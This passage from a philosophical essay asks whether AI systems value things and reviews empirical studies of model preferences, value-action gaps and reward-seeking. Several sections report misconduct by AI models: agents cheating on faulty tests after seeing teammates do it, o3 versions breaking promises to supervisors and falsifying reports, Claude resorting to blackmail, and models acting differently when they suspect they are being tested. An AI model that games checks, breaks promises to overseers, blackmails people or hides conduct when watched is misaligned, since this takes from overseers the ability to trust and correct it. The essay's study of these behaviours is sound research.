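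A description of the thermostat's circuit is about as simple as a description of its supposed desires, and it also predicts what the candle will do, so the desires add nothing. In *Understanding Artificial Agency*, Dung uses a similar test to deny that pocket calculators have goals, while allowing that bacteria and chess programs do, at least in a minimal sense. We can predict a chess program's moves better if we suppose that it aims to capture the queen.

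Language models are more like the coffee drinker than the apple in this respect. Suppose we tell a model that Lu is a professor of French history and ask what else is likely to be true of Lu. It may answer that Lu teaches, holds office hours and reads French. We could in principle explain this answer by the model's training data and billions of internal settings, but it is far easier to explain it by supposing that the model believes Lu is a professor and knows what professors do. If it wrongly adds that Lu teaches at Harvard, we can predict that it will say Lu's office is in Cambridge. Lederman and Mahowald say that interpretationists would give up such explanations if a model's answers about everything were wildly inconsistent. They don't expect a better understanding of how models work inside to have this effect, since neuroscience hasn't stopped us from explaining what people do by their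 beliefs.

They also give an argument about names. If someone asks a model for a story with a new name for a historical figure, the model may call Robespierre "Marion Starlight". Nobody had used that name for him before, so it can't have inherited its reference from the training text. On a standard theory, introducing a name requires an intention to refer to someone with it. If models have intentions, it is easy to explain how the new name refers to Robespierre. Otherwise we have to change the theory or deny that the name refers to him.

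Lederman and Mahowald point out that on many theories even fish and spiders have beliefs and desires, so having them doesn't require much of a mind. Valuing something for its own sake is harder to attribute. They quote the computer scientist John McCarthy, who thought it legitimate to ascribe an attitude to a machine when doing so gives us the same information about the machine as it would about a person. If we hear that Mara values the wood for its own sake, we expect her to refuse the developer's money and to keep caring about the wood even if the trust changes its mind. If the trust's agent would switch to drafting leaflets for the developer as soon as someone edited the first line of its file, we could predict its behaviour better by saying that its current task is to protect the wood than by saying that it values the wood.

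### Whose description of the role?

Causal-role functionalists identify a value by its causal role among other states, so their answer depends on how they describe that role. If they follow Lewis and describe it using what everyone knows about the mind, language agents fit the description well. Their designers arranged for stored beliefs and desires to produce plans, and for plans to produce actions, as everyday psychology leads us to expect. The thermostat fits only a very small part of that psychology. Its dial setting and bent strip together cause heating, much as Mara's concern and her belief about the trust together cause a donation, but nothing in it plays the role of alarm, regret or a competing want.

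Psychofunctionalists instead take the description from the scientific theory of human cognition. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that this may rule out language agents, because their inner workings differ so much from ours. Suppose psychologists discovered that human valuing depends on a particular way of learning from reward that also sets off emotions. A file of English sentences that a language model reads every morning would probably contain nothing with that role. Ned Block called psychofunctionalism "chauvinistic" because it could deny mental states to creatures merely for working differently from humans. The complaint has some force here, because nobody who knew Mara would take back the claim that she values the wood after finding out that her brain learns in an unusual way.

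*Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) gives a much shorter description of the role. On its functionalist definition, values rank options by how desirable they are and motivate choices between them. For example, an honest customer who can't afford a book ranks stealing it below leaving without it, even in a shop with no cameras. An artificial agent makes choices, so its model can contain values such as honesty, whereas a bridge makes none and so has no values, whatever its architect's values were. The paper also cites experiments with text-based games in which agents with a model of morality behaved more ethically than agents without one.

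The short definition is meant to refute the claim that all technology is neutral about values, and it is enough for that, but it doesn't capture valuing something for its own sake. One example given with it is a cook who values a dish for being quick to make, which is valuing a means. The definition also covers the radio man, who ranks a radio that is on above one that is off and acts accordingly. A simple thermostat arguably doesn't meet the definition because it doesn't compare options, but a heating controller that compared three schedules and picked the cheapest would seem to meet it.

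### Representing the wood and acting for it

Goldstein and Levinstein think nearly every theory explains beliefs and desires by inner representations, dispositions to act, or both, so they ask separately whether language models have each. In the latest version of their paper, from 2026, they conclude that language models have inner representations but leave open whether they have dispositions to act.

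They consider five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. For instance, an inner state should carry information about the world and affect what the system does. One of their main pieces of evidence is a language model that Li and colleagues trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. The researchers then trained a separate program, called a probe, to guess from the model's internal activity whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time. The model had apparently developed a representation of the board because this helped it predict the next move.

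A model can represent a board, or a wood, without caring what happens to it. A timber merchant may represent the oaks in more detail than Mara does. The evidence suggests that Goldstein and Levinstein are right about representations, but to value something, a system also has to use its representations in the right way.

Goldstein and Levinstein's best evidence that some AI systems have values comes from coding agents, which split large tasks into smaller ones, write and test programs, and try something else when a plan fails. But they also note that an agent's goals come from a user's instructions, and that many agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones. They also cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that vary with the wording of a prompt.

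Whether an agent has memory depends on how people set it up. The agents in Smallville remember earlier days, and the trust's agent has its file. Getting a goal from someone else doesn't seem decisive either. Mara may have first cared about the wood because her grandmother told her to look after it. It matters more whether the concern would outlast the instruction.

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious problem, since a small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does. They suggest two replies. Each session may produce a new agent with its own desires, so that one wants to win at chess and the next wants to write a poem. Or all the varied behaviour may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user.

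If each session produces a new agent, the trust's agent may value the wood for its own sake, though perhaps only until the session ends. If the agent's one underlying goal is to please the user, the wood is only a means to that, as it was a means to a high house price for Tom. We could try to tell which reply is right by convincing the agent that the trust has closed and that nobody will read its work. An agent that wanted only to please its users would then have no reason to keep defending the oaks.

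### Looking for the value inside

On the representational account, whether a system has values depends on whether it has the right inner state, which in a language agent we can read in a file. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply the philosopher Jerry Fodor's three conditions for beliefs and desires: they must have contents that can be true or satisfied, they must have causal powers, and the generalisations of commonsense psychology must be largely true of them. The sentences in a language agent's memory seem to meet all three. Many representationalists think that people have an inner "language of thought", and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that for these agents the language is English.

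A thermostat's dial arguably meets the first two conditions, because its position stands for 20°C and affects the heating. It fails the third because it doesn't fit the common-sense view that someone who wants a thing and learns of a new way to get it will tend to try it. Dung describes a more demanding kind of goal-directedness that would also exclude the thermostat. Such a system represents how valuable various outcomes are, separately represents which actions lead to them, and uses both to choose an action.

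The sentence in the trust's file, "You want the old oak wood to survive," also has to guide what the software does. If the software never opened the file, the sentence would not be anyone's value.

The model itself has no written sentence stating what it values for researchers to read. Goldstein and Levinstein still think the question is easier for representationalists than for interpretationists, because researchers have complete access to a model's inner workings but much less evidence about its behaviour than they have for people. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, reply that such access may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

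Friedman and Duede object to a common method in which researchers pick out an inner state, list the features of a belief or a desire, and check whether the state has them. Their main worry is that different mental states can pass the same checks. Someone can accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer may do during a trial with the claim that a client is innocent. We distinguish acceptance from belief by changing the evidence or what is at stake and seeing what the person does. A probe trained to sort true sentences from false ones can't make this distinction. It may not even track truth, since "what experts widely believe" would fit much of the same data. Friedman and Duede mention one study in which probes trained on affirmative sentences failed on negated ones.

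The same problem would affect a search for values. Suppose a probe finds a pattern of activity in the model that is strong whenever a plan would save the wood. The pattern might represent what is good, or what the user hopes to hear. These two always coincide while the trust is the user, but they differ once the road builder starts using the model, so we have to look at what happens to the pattern then. Friedman and Duede want researchers to vary a model's training and instructions, its prompts, the tools it can use and how much of a conversation it retains.

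Friedman and Duede consider a list of eight features of desire that Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever take from Timothy Schroeder. It includes acting to bring something about, being pleased when it seems to have happened, believing that it is good, and noticing information about it. A system has the desire if it has enough of these features, which makes this a profile account. Friedman and Duede suspect that we will need to watch what a system does in different circumstances to find out whether it qualifies. They borrow a comparison from a 2017 neuroscience paper by John Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather on its own.

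A representationalist can accept most of this and still hold that behaviour is only evidence of the inner state. That evidence can also be poor. Friedman and Duede themselves note that models' reports about how they work are often misleading, and that a system might behave differently when it detects that it is being observed. If researchers suppressed the pattern of activity and the model stopped objecting to the road, they would learn something about the cause of its objections that they might never have learned from observation alone.

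But that experiment also relies on the model's behaviour, so Friedman and Duede seem right that researchers can't identify a value by examining only the model's inner mechanisms. They don't dismiss research on those mechanisms, but they deny that it provides the largest part of the explanation. Their argument is about how we should investigate AI systems, and it leaves open whether a value is the inner state or the pattern of behaviour.

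### What if it feels nothing?

The answer is least definite on the profile account, because the profile for valuing includes dispositions to feel. Suppose the trust's agent has no conscious experience. Of the eight conditionals for Mara, it could satisfy those about action, attention, deliberation, effects on other states and the flood barrier. It would also say that the wood is worth protecting, and let us grant for now that it would mean it. But it wouldn't be sad if the oaks fell, so it would have no sadness to regard as fitting.

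With equal weights, the agent's fit is 6/8, or 0.75, which is higher than the 0.63 scored by the man who sends money every spring. The agent's fit rises to 0.83 if action and deliberation count for more, as in the earlier example, and falls to 0.5 if the two conditionals about emotion count for more. Anyone who finds it absurd that the agent fits the profile better than the man has a reason to give feelings more weight, or to treat them as more than items on a list.

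On the account Schwitzgebel defends, a system without experience lacks one of the three classes of disposition entirely, so it is at best a partial match. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini likewise read his theory of belief as implying that an AI system that behaves and thinks like a believer but has no experiences is a borderline case.

They doubt that the theory needs dispositions to feel. They say Schwitzgebel doesn't argue that a theory with these dispositions explains more than one with only dispositions to act and think. They also think we can conceive of someone who acts purely from duty and takes no pleasure in it, but still desires to do what is right. And if intelligent aliens visited us, we could plausibly know that they had beliefs and desires while being unsure whether they were conscious.

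These are good reasons to leave feelings out of a theory of belief or desire, but weaker reasons to leave them out of a theory of valuing. The dutiful person could keep a promise to protect the wood without valuing it, just as a conscientious lawyer can defend a client without caring about him. We might know from the way the aliens traded that they wanted molybdenum, but still wonder whether it mattered to them.

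We leave speech out of the profile when we judge whether a dog values something, but it isn't obvious that we can leave out feelings in the same way when we judge an AI system. Scheffler, Kolodny and Wallace all treat emotional vulnerability as part of valuing, so on their views a system that can't feel anything lacks part of the attitude, regardless of why it can't.

The profile might be able to include emotions without requiring sensations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss theories on which pleasure depends on desire, such as Schroeder's view that pleasure represents an overall increase in the satisfaction of one's desires. They suggest that designers could add a step in which a language agent reviews each action and judges how far it has promoted its goals. The trust's agent might then count as displeased when a storm brought down two of the oaks. It might change its plans, pay more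 attention to the remaining trees and be slower to take up other work, much as Mara did in her week of misery. A profile theorist could accept this as a kind of grief if they think grief matters for its effects on attention and choices, but not if they think it matters because of how it feels to Mara.

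## What tests of AI models' values measure

The trust's agent is imaginary, so we can suppose that it would be slower to take up other work after a storm. To learn how a real model would respond, researchers have to put it in a situation and see what it does. Most tests check only one or two conditionals like the eight on Mara's list.

### Forced choices between outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs of sentences drawn from a list of 500 sentences about the world. One sentence might be that the model receives a pet parrot, and the other that AI systems gain the legal right to own property. The model had to say which it preferred by answering only "A" or "B". The researchers also reversed the order of the options, because a model that always answers "A" has shown no preference between the outcomes.

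They then looked for numbers that would predict the answers. In their statistical model, each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers. The chance of choosing *x* over *y* is:

> P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

The function Φ turns the gap between the two averages into a probability, which is 0.5 if there is no gap and approaches 1 as the gap grows. Suppose saving a wood has an average utility of 1, building a road has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5. The formula gives Φ(1), so the model should choose saving the wood about 84% of the time.

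Larger models' choices fitted such a ranking better. They also contained fewer cycles, such as preferring the wood to the road, the road to a school, and the school to the wood. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed a cycle. Random answers would form one a quarter of the time, since two of the eight ways to answer three such questions are circular. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that large models have value systems in a meaningful sense.

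If valuing something is just being disposed to choose it, this is strong evidence. But the models only printed a letter, and answering "A" doesn't save a wood. The test comes closest to measuring the conditional about Mara's judgement, though it can't show that the models mean what they say. When the models could answer in their own words, for instance about which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest ones named their highest-ranked option just over 60% of the time. That is far better than guessing among many paintings, but the ranking still often failed to predict the answer.

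Mazeika and colleagues also looked for instrumental valuing. They wrote 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. One start might have a 70% chance of leading to the good ending, and the other a 20% chance. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad one 0, someone who cares about the starts only as means should value them at 0.7 and 0.2. Larger models came closer to this pattern, so they seem to rank some things as means. The researchers did not run the persistence test or check the conditionals about emotion and attention.

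The best-known result is that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. To calculate this rate, the researchers fitted a curve, *a* ln(*N*) + *b*, to the utility of saving *N* lives in each country. If *a* is the same for both countries, one Japanese life is worth *N* American lives when ln(*N*) equals the difference between the two values of *b*, divided by *a*. A rate of ten to one therefore needs a difference of only 2.3*a*. If *a* is 0.1, which means the model hardly responds to the number of lives, the difference is 0.23. With the same variances as before, the model would then choose one Japanese life over one American life only 59% of the time. The true value of *a* may be larger, but a large exchange rate doesn't by itself show a strong preference.

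### When the form of the question changes

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the value of lives in 11 countries, taking every possible pair. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, the model favoured some countries over others, as in the earlier study. When they added a middle option, "No preference", it chose that option for every pair.

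GPT-4o would therefore favour one country fairly predictably if it had to, and would decline to if it could. Khan and colleagues think the forced choices mostly reflect the way the researchers asked. A critic could reply that the neutral answer is only politeness, since a host who says she likes all her guests equally may still seat her favourite beside her. Mazeika and colleagues similarly remark that the model may deny such preferences if someone asks it directly. But we learn of the host's preference from her seating plan, which is a different kind of response from her answers. Neither team had comparable evidence for GPT-4o, such as how it would distribute medicine between countries. Without that, the forced choices could equally come from a habit of breaking ties, just as someone indifferent between two options may still always pick the first in the alphabet.

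The same researchers put 180 survey questions to five models and varied only the presentation. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is the standard deviation between the 15 countries whose people had answered the same questions. In another test, the models rated pairs of cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The largest shift in that test came from asking the models to give their reasons before their ratings.

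People's answers to surveys also depend on wording, but Mara wouldn't turn against the wood because the trust had printed "strongly agree" at the bottom of the list of answers. A preference that appears in only one format is like the obedience of a dog that sits only for its master. Khan and colleagues tested judgement in many forms, and their hiring task also tested deliberation, since a model could treat a candidate's outlook as a reason for or against hiring. They did not test whether the models would act on their answers when doing so had consequences.

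### Comparing what models say with what they choose

Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025), in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, examined whether models' stated values match the actions they choose. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics to make 132 settings, such as work in India or religion in the United States, and tested seven models on 56 values in each. In one task, a model rated its agreement with each value. In the other, it chose between two descriptions of actions, one expressing the value and one rejecting it. The second task used 14,784 descriptions, two for each value in each setting.

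The two answers conflicted in 14% of cases for GPT-4o and 19% for GPT-3.5-turbo, with the other models in between. In one conflict, a model rejected "social power" at work in India, then chose the description of someone who makes the team's decisions and enforces its deadlines. In nearly all of GPT-3.5-turbo's conflicts, it likewise rejected a value in words and then chose conduct expressing it.

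Shen and colleagues emphasise a different score, which was highest for GPT-4o-mini (0.56) and lowest for GPT-3.5-turbo (0.18). These figures look much worse than conflict rates of 14% to 19% because the score measures only how well the two tasks agree about the values a model rejects. Models rejected only 20–30% of the values, so random answers would score about 0.3. The conflict rate can instead be misleadingly low, since a model that approved of everything in both tasks would have no conflicts.

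The "actions" in this study are sentences that a model picks from a pair, so the researchers compared one kind of judgement with another. Enforcing a deadline also needn't express a love of power, since many people do it because the work is late. To test the conditional about action, researchers would have to give the model control of a team's calendar and see what it did.

Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, first asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, putting three versions of the question to each model 100 times. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 often mentioned consciousness, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 leaned towards AI and creativity. Each model then explored a virtual building with four rooms containing letters. The letters in one room were about the model's favourite topics, and those in the others contained coding problems,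 repetitive tasks and hostile criticism.

In some sessions the model could go where it liked. In others, entering the favourite room cost 20 coins and entering the room of criticism cost 2. In a third set, the favourite room paid 2 coins and the room of criticism paid 20. Each model had ten sessions of each kind. The table gives the average number of letters each model read per session, first in the favourite room and then in the room of criticism.

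| Model | Free choice | Favourite room costs most | Criticism pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6 / 2.0 | 6.0 / 4.0 | 3.6 / 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8 / 2.3 | 3.8 / 3.6 | 2.5 / 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6 / 2.4 | 3.3 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 5.8 |

Opus 4 read most in its favourite room in all three conditions. Sonnet 4 had a much stronger preference when it was free to choose, but gave it up when criticism brought a larger reward. Sonnet 3.7 visited its favourite room hardly more often than chance, despite its stated preferences.

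This is a little like the developer's offer to Mara and Tom, except that the coins bought nothing. Tagliabue and Dung acknowledge that they gave the models no reason to want coins, so a model that ignored the coins gave up nothing. Models also earned coins by entering a room, whether or not they read anything there. Sonnet 3.7 collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes by repeatedly entering and leaving the room of criticism. In one session, Opus 4 called its pursuit of coins hypocritical in a diary entry and stayed in the hallway. A person who did that would seem to disown the desire for coins, as the unwilling addict disowns his craving. But a model might write such an entry only because it suits the character it is playing.

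The rooms tested judgement and action together, and added costs to test deliberation. They did not show whether the models wanted to discuss consciousness for its own sake or because they expected the experimenters to find it interesting.

In a second experiment, Tagliabue and Dung gave models a 42-statement well-being questionnaire with possible totals from 42 to 294. Opus 4 averaged 178, but 204 when asked to put its answers in a code block. Sonnet 3.7 went from 210 to 253 when it first had to rate a fictional conversation between two friends on a park bench. Yet within each version of the prompt, the answers were largely consistent, even though a fresh copy of the model answered each question. The researchers compare this to nudging a radio dial and landing on another station. If they are right, answers that agree under one prompt may still be poor evidence of what the model will do under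 another.

### Looking for pleasant and unpleasant states

Asking a model how it feels is a weak test of the conditional about emotion, because the model may have learned what to say from human writing. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) reviews three studies that looked for better evidence. Its subject is functional valence, meaning states that do what pleasant and unpleasant feelings do, whether or not anyone consciously feels them.

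Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic recorded Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity while it read stories about characters with 171 different emotions. The main dimension on which the activity patterns differed correlated at 0.81 with people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Ren and colleagues let models end a conversation at any point. Models tended to do so more often in the kinds of conversation that they ranked as making them less happy. Han and colleagues trained a small model to navigate a maze with good and bad tiles. They found an internal dimension that also tracked success on unrelated problems. When they pushed the model towards the "failure" end of this dimension, it expressed self-doubt and kept restarting its reasoning.

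Williams accepts that these states range from positive to negative, vary in strength, and arise in predictable situations without anyone asking about them. But a belief about someone else's mood could have all these features. Feelings also make the individual who has them seek more or less of something. They belong to that individual, influence what that individual notices and remembers, and may provide a common scale for comparing very different options.

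The evidence on these further points is thin. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made Claude more likely to resort to blackmail, but strengthening the pattern for either happiness or sadness made it less likely, so unpleasantness alone doesn't explain the effect. A model might end a conversation because it judges the topic inappropriate. The best evidence for a common scale comes from a fourth study, by Gilg and colleagues, who strengthened one internal pattern in a model and got it to choose tasks it would otherwise have avoided. They found no such effect in a larger model. Even a state that ranks tasks and drives choices may be a preference without any pleasure in it, like that of the man who turns on radios.

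The most serious problem is that the emotions may not be Claude's own. Claude used the same patterns for its own apparent emotions as for those of users and fictional characters, and a novelist can represent Mara's misery after the storm without feeling it. Claude might have some further process that makes an emotion its own, but the study found no sign of one. None of the three studies tested whether the states affect attention or memory. One could test for an effect on attention by giving the trust's agent bad news about the oaks and checking whether it then noticed more threats in the council's papers. Williams concludes that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out functional valence in language models.

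### Changing what a model believes

Models trained by reinforcement learning can be as hard to tell apart as Mara and Tom in an ordinary year. An automatic grader scores their answers, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader rewards what users want, a model that serves users and one that serves the grader will behave alike.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested models for reward-seeking by changing what they believed. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task by any means while the company's leaders insist on honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described what each party wanted but not how any model behaved, so the copies had no example to imitate.

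The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the job. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and 9% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. The late version also had a much larger gap in a second task, which tempted it to falsify reports.

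This is close to a direct test of Stalnaker's formula, which implies that if a model wants the grader's approval, its actions should change with its beliefs about the grader. The late version's actions did change in this way. It usually kept its promise when it thought honesty would score well and usually broke it otherwise, which suggests that it valued keeping the promise mainly as a means, if at all.

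Højmark and colleagues point out that their measure can't distinguish a model that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it in order to avoid modification or gain influence later. One could test for this by teaching a model that approval no longer affects anything else and seeing whether it still seeks approval. The researchers tested action and deliberation under different beliefs, but not emotion or attention.

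Training a model on new documents could also create the disposition that the researchers meant to measure, just as the survey might make Tom fall in love with the oaks. The training had at least one side effect, since both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises, perhaps because they mentioned honesty so often. But the method generally gave the right answer for models deliberately trained to please one party, although a model trained to please users seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tasks. A side effect of the documents also wouldn't easily explain why the gap was so much larger late in training. That trend comes from a single training run, so other models may not follow it.

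### Changing the company a model keeps

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) changed what agents saw their teammates do. Across 17 experiments, 20,111 agents solved programming problems that included one faulty test, which correct code would fail. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade code designed only to pass the faulty test.

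Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When they could see a record of the system accepting a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

Vaid offers two explanations of the other agents' behaviour, with different implications for whether they ever valued following the rule. The first is that the word "accepted" acts as permission. The agents come to believe that the rule doesn't really apply, much as Mara fells an oak when she believes it is diseased, and they may care about the rule as much as before. The second is that the agents learn how to cheat from the teammate's code. If so, many of the agents that behaved well alone would have cheated if they had known how.

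There is evidence for both explanations. Some agents worked alone and saw no cheat, but their instructions said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of these 68 agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that worked with an empty record and without that instruction, which supports the first explanation. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which supports the second, because that label is hard to read as permission.

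Seeing a cheat may also have changed the agents' dispositions, at least briefly. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figure fell to 39%, so most of the effect didn't outlast the conversation.

These experiments tested how agents acted in an unusually wide range of circumstances, but not whether the agents that followed the rule did so for its own sake.

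### No value, part of one, or a hidden one?

When a model gives only some of the responses we would expect from something that values honesty, it might not value honesty, it might be an in-between case like Alfred with his gratitude, or something might be masking the rest of the profile.

The first answer is the most plausible when a response depends on the form of the question and nothing else the model does suggests the same value. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by country is like this, and so is Sonnet 3.7's stated interest in AI and creativity. Opus 4 looks more like an in-between case, because it named its favourite topics, went to them when it was free to, and still read about them most when the coin incentives favoured another room. It is not known whether it was also pleased to find such letters, so even a generous profile theorist should say only that it kind of values discussing consciousness.

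Valuing a rule for its own sake includes keeping to it when others get away with breaking it. This counts against saying that GPT-5.6 Luna valued following the rule and that the accepted cheat masked this. Its good behaviour does return when the interference goes away, as one would expect with a mask. A single warning from an honest teammate reduced the number of cheats from 61 in 80 to 12, and a second reduced it to 2. But if Mara stopped caring about the oaks whenever she saw a neighbour fell one without a fine, we would say that her love of the wood had never been very strong, not that the neighbour had masked it.

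A competing aim can also outweigh a value without removing it, as Mara's concern for her father does when she votes for the road. An agent that cared about the rule could still show its concern while breaking it, for instance by cheating and then reporting the faulty test. In one example from Højmark and colleagues, the late version of o3 noted that the company's leaders objected to broken promises, broke its promise anyway and didn't tell the user. This is evidence that the model knew about the leaders' wishes, but not that it cared about them.

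A model may respond differently if it suspects it is being tested. GPT-5.5, for example, took a conflict between users and a grader for a test and sided with the users. Suspicion can therefore hide a disposition to please graders, and can make a model seem to value something when it doesn't. It is difficult to prevent because the test itself may cause it. In Tagliabue and Dung's pilot sessions, Opus 4 often guessed that it was being tested. It stopped doing so in the main experiment, perhaps because they had changed the tone of the critical letters. Højmark and colleagues taught beliefs through training partly because a model might recognise from a preference stated in its prompt that it was being tested.

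Suspicion is less of a problem when researchers compare two versions of one situation. Both copies of the late o3 faced the same supervisor and forbidden tool, so they had similar reasons to suspect a test. If suspicion had simply made them behave well, both would have kept their promises.
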